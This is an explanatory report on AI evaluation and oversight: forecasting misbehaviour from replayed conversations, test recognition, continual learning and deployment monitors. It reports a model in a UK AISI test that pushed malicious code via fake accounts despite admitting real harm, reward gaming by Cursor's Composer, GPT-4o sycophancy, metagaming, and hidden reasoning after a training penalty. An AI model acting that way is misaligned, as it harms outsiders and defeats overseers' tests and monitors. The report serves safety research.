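A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's messages have changed since the developer collected the sample. To measure the effect of the simulation, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with it. The model and the inputs were the same as in real use, so any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of changed inputs, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to these conversations with its simulated replies to the older sample.

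The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do.

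It may also make changes in inputs look less important than they are. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and people probably used them for much the same purposes. A model with new tools or much greater ability could attract requests that are rare in the old conversations, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work. For the typical behaviour, rates also varied more while one model was in use than they changed from that model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the product. The researchers now think the most recent conversations are the best sample.

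Each simulation covers a single reply. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But the opening of each conversation is taken from someone's conversation with the older model, so the method can't show how months of talking to the new one would change what that person writes.

The simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still uses hard prompts and expert attacks to look for rare but serious failures.

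The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. This was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in these conversations, and it was fairly common, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit would find something rarer.

### Agents and outside testers

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on what their tools return, and the files and websites they used have often changed since the original session. A tester can't simply give an unreleased model access to live systems either, because it might do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

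Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI staff had with GPT-5.4 and continued them with GPT-5.5. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services.

To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed another model two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still spot the difference.

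The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on sessions from its own period of use, and the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is good evidence that simulated tools can work for coding. It is less direct evidence than a forecast for a new model would be, because an agent that departs completely from the original session will request results that nobody has recorded.

Because outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

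Hiding a model's written reasoning from graders also raised the average error on WildChat from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 for the kinds of misbehaviour that involve dishonesty, though a difference that size could be due to chance. An outside tester could use public conversations to notice large differences between chatbots, but the study didn't check whether such conversations would work for testing agents.

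### Tests that look like tests

Replayed conversations also make the test much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It judged real conversations to be tests 5.4% of the time and simulated ones 5.1% of the time. It recognised benchmarks and purpose-built safety tests as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the time. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often homework, or people trying out the chatbot.

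If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, and the model recognised every test but also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, about 98% of the conversations it labelled as tests would be real.

A model may also be able to recognise a test without thinking about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned a possible test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations. It did so in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims the developer doesn't share. The rate varied widely across the 15 scenarios in that set. It was 44% in one about sabotaging a safety test and zero in eight others. In the tests of ability, the model never mentioned a test of alignment, though it could identify almost all of those tests as tests when asked.

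Training can increase this kind of reasoning without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed an older OpenAI model, o3, through part of the training meant to improve its abilities. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. They use "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. Such reasoning could help a model score well.

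In the scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied closely, more metagaming didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. In one scenario, where the model was under pressure to falsify records, metagaming fell during later training from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

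### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. UK AISI was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems (UK AISI, *Incident Report*).

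Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

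At first, AISI wasn't sure when the agent had realised that its actions were real, or how far it had believed itself to be in a fictional scenario, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August. In its written reasoning, the agent called the people it was attacking "personas".

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published a replay of the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the task from just before the attack, with another model simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. A long task can produce more text than a model can handle, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test,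 then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 additions, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

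A test of direct questions would therefore have given the wrong impression of this model, even when the model had accurate facts. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

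Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 showed a kind of motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments for saying no, the answer that would let it carry on. For example, it inferred that the project's owner must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers it even cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the opposite answer. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data.

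### Better behaviour or better detection?

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

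The newer Claude models look far safer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better values rather than from being better at detecting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

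The two models with no recorded attacks stopped for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so it might well attack where the obstacles were smaller. Even if Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack had been fully independent, its true attack rate in these scenarios could be as high as 1%.

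GPT-6 Astra's result has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that detects that its victims don't exist may act more recklessly than it would in reality, so 32% could be too high. The corresponding figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models.

Testers can't simply discount misbehaviour by a model that reasons that its situation isn't real, because models also reason this way in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports such reasoning in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The testers had told the models that they were in a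 simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

### Recognising real use

The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that developers worry too much about whether a model can recognise tests and too little about whether it can recognise real use. Suppose a model has harmful aims and hides them whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests and judges each situation separately, it will still reveal its aims in about ten of every 1,000 tests, and one may be enough to stop the release.

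Suppose a model behaves well unless it is certain that a situation is real. It will pass every test, even if it never recognises one as a test, and misbehave only in the small share of real situations that it recognises as real. More realistic tests don't solve this problem, because some real situations may still contain details that no tester could fake.

The argument is sound, but it assumes a model that has lasting hidden aims, knows it will be tested before release, and plans around those tests. The essay offers no evidence that any current model does this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked samples of OpenAI's real traffic for metagaming, and none of the cases they confirmed showed awareness of being in real use.

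Current models are also bad at telling tests from real use. In AISI's 100 scenarios, every internet service was simulated, yet all the models except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. A model that waited to misbehave until it felt certain it was in real use, but was sometimes wrong, would eventually misbehave in a simulation, where the testers could catch it. GPT-6 Astra did much better at telling the two apart, so developers probably can't count on such mistakes for long.

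Replaying real conversations offers a partial answer, because the replay contains whatever details made the original look real. A chatbot that misbehaves only when it sees those details would also misbehave in the replay, if the sample included them. Agents are harder to test this way because they can probe their surroundings over hundreds of steps, and the simulated tools have to stay convincing at every step.

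## Do test results still hold when a system learns after release?

A test result describes the system as it was when tested, however realistic the test was. If the system keeps learning after release, the result may stop being accurate even if people keep asking the same kinds of questions.

Fazl Barez (2026), writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* how a developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and then releases it. Because the weights are frozen, a government institute's test results describe the same model that people will use, and the institute's report stays valid until the developer releases a new version. The classical test for classifiers also assumes a fixed system.

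Training and use are becoming harder to separate. Developers train models on what people do with them and use models for real work before releasing them. Released systems also adapt to their users, which researchers call continual learning.

### Training on real use

Much of a coding model's training takes place in environments that imitate a programmer's computer. Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the imitation has to be as close as possible. The model can sometimes detect a fake environment, and then it behaves differently.

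*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor also trains its coding model, Composer, on real use. The company collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, runs the new version through a set of tests, and releases it if the results haven't got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial comparing versions on real users, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

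A company that released a version every five hours would release more than 1,700 a year. If an outside institute took a week to assess one of them, the company would have released about 30 more by the time the report came out.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Cursor reported over 400 million requests a day, and ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* says each cycle took one and a half to two hours. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. People therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

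Composer also learned two ways to get around its rewards. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

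Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes such cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users notice when the work isn't done. However, some users get the bad version before the company can fix it.

### The sycophancy update

The best-known failure of training on users' reactions happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together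 weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

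In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem from the start. The results didn't go out of date, because OpenAI released the same version it had tested. The trial with real users was also a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice is bad. Relying on such a test is a version of the mistake of testing a classifier on its training data.

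### Real work before release

Companies also use models for real work before releasing them. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. A mathematical proof is fairly safe to request from an untested model because people or programs can check it before anyone relies on it, but an unreleased agent that edits a company's own software could do damage straight away. Safety tests run just before public release come too late for work of this kind.

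### Four levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four levels by what changes when they learn. A frozen system treats every query separately. The other three levels can occur together in one product.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Public use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Single queries to a model with no memory |
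| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Almost all chatbots and agents |
| Stored memory | Notes, files or a database | From one session to the next | Common in chatbots and coding agents |
| Changed weights | The model itself | Until further training | Rare, and mostly in research |

They write the output distribution of such a system as

p(output | state, input).

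The state is everything the system carries over from its past, such as the earlier conversation, saved notes and current weights. After each turn, the system updates the state using the latest input, its own output and any feedback. In a frozen system the state never changes, so the output distribution depends only on the input, and a rate measured before release applies to every user. If the state can change, two people who type the same question may get answers drawn from different distributions, and so may one person who asks it in January and again in June.

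Changing a system's state can change its test results a lot, even when its weights stay the same. This happened on ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden reasoning as well as its notes.

A system's inputs can change along with its state. A chatbot's reply affects what its user asks next, and an agent chooses which files to open. Testers therefore can't rely on a fixed list of inputs, because a system that had learned something different would have received different inputs.

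In-context learning and stored memory are already widely used, but changing a large chatbot's weights while people use it is not. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that the weights of leading models stay frozen after deployment. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, also describes deployed language models as mostly static. Cursor's models are a partial exception because their weights change several times a day in response to use, but each version is a tested release that stays fixed until the next one. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary new releases from their definition of continual learning.

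The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. Researchers disagree about how soon they will overcome it. Barez thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still far off by the standards of AI, while Transformer quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicting that it would be solved satisfactorily that year. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning by updating weights may be closer than people assume.

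In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers. One of the model's edits raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 points, and its accuracy kept rising over eight sessions. The paper, from November 2026, still describes language models as normally trained once and then frozen.

### A coding assistant after six months

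Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, has only a limited ability to exploit software flaws, and writes secure code by default. Normally, these findings hold until the developer releases a second version. Barez then supposes that CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

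Over the next six months, CodeBot works with many security researchers who have legitimate reasons to discuss how attacks work. It learns from these conversations and gets better at exploiting flaws, although nobody meant to teach it this. The testers' finding that its ability was limited no longer applies.

CodeBot's refusals may weaken too. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals testing their own systems. Most are telling the truth, but suppose that five out of every 100 are not. If CodeBot gives in to all 100, those five will probably be satisfied as well. A reward based on satisfaction then records 100 successes and none of the harm that the five go on to do, so CodeBot learns to give in more often.

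Gradual change like this is hard to detect by comparing each version with the one before. Suppose CodeBot initially complies with 0.3% of harmful requests, and each daily update multiplies that rate by 1.01. The rate reaches 1.8% after 180 days, but the first update raises it only to 0.303%. A tester would need about 25 million prompts per version just to bring the margin of error down to the size of that first increase. If the tester instead compared the day-180 version with the original, about 1,000 prompts for each would usually be enough to detect the change.

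Tests of learning systems don't always compare the updated system with the version originally deployed. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for programs that plan how a self-driving car should move, makes this comparison for a series of weight updates. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks and protocols it lists did so or counted the cases in which an update made the program worse.

### The evidence at each level

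CodeBot is a thought experiment. How much of it has happened in real systems depends on the level of learning.

Researchers have directly observed problems with in-context learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite studies in which models became less capable over long conversations, and others in which people got past a model's safeguards over several turns. These changes disappear when the session ends. Testers can reproduce them fairly easily, since they only need to hold long conversations with the model.

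There is less evidence about stored memory. OpenAI saw some cases in which a user's saved memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally increased it. Pacchiardi and colleagues say only that the problems seen within a session could plausibly occur with stored memory too. Bad behavior would then last longer than one session, because the system could reread the same notes in later ones.

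Most of the evidence on changed weights comes from deliberate fine-tuning. In one study that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave much more broadly. In another case, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. Chan reports in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that even ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. Controlled experiments by the security company Irregular, in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, show that an agent with access to its own model's weights may retrain that model without being told to.

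These results show that further training can have unintended effects, which makes the CodeBot story believable. They don't show how often such effects would occur in a system that learned continually. Fine-tuning is usually a single round of training on a narrow set of examples, whereas a popular assistant would learn from many kinds of conversations, and its developer could add safety training along the way. Varied data might cancel out some of the side effects. But Pacchiardi and colleagues expect gradual, cumulative learning to create more opportunities for failure.

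Composer's two tricks are the most direct evidence because they came from repeated training on live use. They support the idea that a model will learn whatever its users' reactions reward. But both tricks were ways of avoiding a penalty, and neither involved a loss of safety training. The idea that months of everyday use would weaken a model's refusals is still a conjecture. None of these researchers has observed this in a widely used system, and hardly any such systems update their weights from live use.

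### Long trials with pauses for testing

Chan argues that current safety tests cost too much to repeat after every update. In Chan's example, 500 large companies each have a model that updates every minute, and together they produce 720,000 versions a day. Personal assistants that learned separately about each user would multiply that number.

Repeated testing could also make the tests less reliable. If the system learns from everything it encounters, it will learn from the test questions too, and may get better at passing without getting safer. Barez describes a related possibility: CodeBot learns to recognize the signs of a formal test and becomes more cautious only when it sees them.

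Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as its initial state. Before release, testers would run many copies of the system through long trials in a controlled environment. Some copies would receive inputs chosen by the testers, including attempts to corrupt them. Others would talk to simulated users who react to what they say, and a third group would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the testers would switch off learning so that the copies couldn't learn from the test, measure each copy's capabilities and propensities, and then let it resume learning.

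The trials would show what a system might turn into, and how often. They would also provide data for a program that forecasts how a copy will behave. Each example would record a copy's state, the inputs it was about to receive, and its behaviour when the testers next measured it. After release, the program would estimate whether a real user's copy was likely to develop problems, ideally early enough for the developer to intervene.

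This would be a lot of work. If testers ran 200 copies for a simulated six months, paused them every week and gave each one 1,000 prompts, they would have to grade 5.2 million answers. That is still much less work than testing every user's copy after every update.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not test the whole scheme in an experiment. For one part of it, they cite an existing study by Bigelow and colleagues. That study used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation, which is much easier than forecasting six months of learning.

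The trials would also have to be realistic. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that testers could generate a memory store as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up in real use. A real assistant's notes from June might refer to a decision in March that followed from a mistake in January. Simulating such a history before release could take too long.

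### Two ways the forecasts could fail

Even with realistic trials, two properties of learning systems could defeat the forecasts.

One is sensitivity to small differences, which also limits weather forecasts. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference d between two starting states grows to about

d × e^(λt)

after time t, where λ is a number called the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose that differences between two copies of an assistant double every week. A difference of one part in a million would then grow to full size in about 20 weeks. If the testers measured the starting state a thousand times more precisely, they would gain only another ten weeks.

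Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that two almost identical copies of a learning system could drift far apart, because the system's calculations are complex enough to amplify small changes. They don't claim to have found this in a deployed system. A single pair of copies that did so would show that it can happen, but ruling it out is much harder because trials cover only some of the states a system could reach.

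Sensitivity would make it hard to predict which copies will go wrong. A developer might still be able to estimate how many will, but only if the trials sample the same range of users and experiences that the copies will encounter after release.

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into several different patterns of behaviour, depending on where it starts. Mathematicians call these end states attractors. Suppose a coding assistant keeps a large store of notes about whether it checked its work on past tasks. For each new task, it reads three notes at random, does what most of them record, and saves a new note. If 60% of the notes record that it skipped the check, the chance that it skips the next one is

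0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

That is more than 60%, so the share of such notes rises, and the assistant gradually stops checking its work at all. If the share starts at 40%, the chance is 35.2%, so the share falls and the assistant ends up checking everything.

If testers started every trial at 40%, they would see only careful assistants, however many trials they ran, but a user whose notes started at 60% would get a careless one. Someone who wanted to corrupt an assistant could add just enough notes to push the share past half. The assistant would then raise the share further on its own, so the damage would continue after the attack ended.

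Neither obstacle is inevitable. If a developer chose a learning method in which every update made two copies with the same experiences more alike, small differences between them would die out, as they did in the traffic forecasts when drivers reacted weakly. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend looking for such methods and starting long trials of current systems that have memory, to find out how serious the obstacles are. They accept that it may be impossible to avoid both in a general-purpose system.

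### The case for retesting and readable memory

The problem seems manageable for now. Weights mostly change in separate releases, and a developer can test each release before anybody uses it. Companies have retrained spam filters and other classifiers this way for years.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters further trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B for work in law, tax and journalism, checking at each stage that it kept its other skills. The researchers call this continual learning, although all of it took place before release. The model's average score over a wide range of benchmarks rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, and they report that the method almost completely eliminated forgetting.

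Some scores did fall, with coding going from 43.9% to 39.9% and a safety measure called robustness from 66.7% to 60.3%. The developers could find these losses and decide whether to accept them because they had a finished version to test. They would not have that opportunity if the system's weights changed separately for each user.

Retesting finds only the problems people think to test for, as the sycophancy update showed. Separate releases still helped, because OpenAI had the previous version and could restore it for everyone within days of discovering the fault.

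Stored memory is also easier to deal with than changed weights. Barez points out that people can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that overseers can also check readable notes. It expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests before release will be good enough for systems that learn through text and can't drift far from the tested version.

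*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good notes can replace weight updates in most practical work. If so, companies will have less reason to release systems whose weights keep changing. According to the essay on safety and alignment, they will probably be reluctant to do so anyway, and may keep such systems mostly for their own research while regularly releasing tested snapshots to the public. Test results for the snapshots would then remain valid, but the company's own staff would be working with a system that had changed since its last test.

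Reading an assistant's memory may not reveal why it behaves badly. A person can spot a note that says "never check the code", but the assistant in the example became careless through thousands of accurate notes about ordinary tasks. A tester can still check whether the notes are the cause by giving the same request to a copy with an empty memory and comparing the results over repeated runs. The tester can then put the notes back in batches until the behaviour returns. If the weights have changed, the nearest equivalent is to test earlier saved versions. If every user's assistant had its own weights, the developer would have to keep a series of versions for each user.

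## Can monitoring and rules for updates make up for what tests miss?

Developers also use monitors, which are systems that examine a model's inputs, outputs, actions or written reasoning while people are using it. Because monitors work on real requests, they can catch failures that no tester thought to look for, including some that appear only after the model has changed. But monitors make mistakes, and they often have to find a few bad outputs among millions of good ones.

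### What monitors check

An input monitor reads each request and can block it before the model answers. An output monitor reads the answer and can stop it before it reaches the user. When the model is an agent, a monitor can also check the commands the model runs and the files it changes. Other monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may reveal a plan to cheat.

Many monitors are classifiers. They sort open-ended text into a short list of labels, such as "allow" and "block", so a developer can measure their error rates with the classical test. Like other classifiers, they are vulnerable to attack and may do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

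For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters Anthropic built for its models wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard benchmark and 26% of those in a harder one. Larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes without becoming easier to get past. Anthropic's current filters may be much better, but a company whose users were research chemists would have learned little from the 1.5% figure.

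Google DeepMind had a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, so they need little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs worked poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New designs fixed this, but the probes worked well across many kinds of input only if their training data was varied too. The researchers got the best accuracy for little compute by pairing probes with a language model instructed to act as a classifier. Google now uses probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

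### One correct alarm in a hundred

Suppose one output in 100,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 99% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. Among ten million outputs, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 good ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

The monitor's error rates are low, but the failure is so rare that false alarms still far outnumber correct ones. The same monitor would be far more useful for a more common failure. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, and at that rate two thirds of the alarms would be correct.

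How much the false alarms matter depends on how the company responds to them. If the monitor only blocks the flagged replies, users lose one good reply in 1,000, which many companies would accept. If the company suspends the user's account after every alarm, nearly all the suspensions will be unjustified. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms from ten million outputs will take about 840 hours.

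### When a second reviewer helps

Developers can reduce the false alarms by sending flagged outputs to a second reviewer, which may be a slower and more careful model. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that test computer security, gives the formula for how much this helps. It describes each reviewer by a likelihood ratio, Λ, which is the share of bad outputs it flags divided by the share of good outputs it flags. The monitor above has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. If Ω is the odds that an output is bad before anyone checks it, the share of correct alarms after both stages is

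Ω × Λ₁ × Λ₂ / (1 + Ω × Λ₁ × Λ₂).

Suppose the second reviewer confirms 95% of the bad outputs it receives and 1% of the good ones, a ratio of 95. The share of alarms that are correct then rises from 1% to 48%, although the two stages together catch slightly fewer bad outputs than the first stage alone.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer automatically repeats even a tenth of the first one's false alarms, most of the improvement disappears:

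| Setup, for ten million outputs | Bad outputs caught (of 100) | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| With an independent second reviewer | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| With a reviewer that repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 94 | 1,090 | 8% |

*Agentic Security* warns that this often happens when both stages use the same family of models with different prompts. If the second stage always agrees with the first, it only adds delay.

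OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests that alarms can be kept rare. IT Brief Australia reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of these alerts were raised because staff were deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour. Fewer than one session in 10,000 raised such an alert, so the rate of false alarms at this level must have been far below the 0.1% in the example.

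It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed. It flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and some they hadn't. But people tend to report problems that are easy to notice, and a monitor may be worse at finding subtler ones. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. This could mean no such behaviour occurred, or that the monitor didn't recognise it.

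### When the model changes and the monitor doesn't

Developers set up their monitors using the version of the model they are about to release. If that model then learns from use, Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the monitor to become more likely to flag requests the model has since learned to handle properly, and more likely to miss new kinds of failure.

The second error can make a system seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the monitor in the example catches 99 of 100 bad outputs at first. Six months later, the system still produces 100 bad outputs in every ten million, but half of them are of a new kind, and the monitor catches only a fifth of those. It now catches about 60 instead of 99, so a developer who counted confirmed failures would think the system had improved by about 40%.

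Planting known failures and checking whether the monitor catches them can expose the problem. OpenAI's staff did something like this when they provoked its coding agents. But this only covers failures that somebody has thought of, and monitoring was supposed to catch the ones nobody had.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Even before release, training can change how much a monitor can detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

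*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start of training there would have been 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied only on the written reasoning would have shown hacks falling by about a tenth.

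In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed in this way, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. But the run was small and no production model came out of it, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so reading the reasoning remained useful. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

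Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could leave out whatever a monitor looks for, though it might not. Developers may also choose designs that show less reasoning. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) discusses a news report that OpenAI was experimenting with such a design, and warns that it could make monitoring a model's reasoning difficult or impossible.

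### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of safeguards can withstand every harmful prompt, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, published the final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. An earlier version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), gives the full argument, which adapts a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

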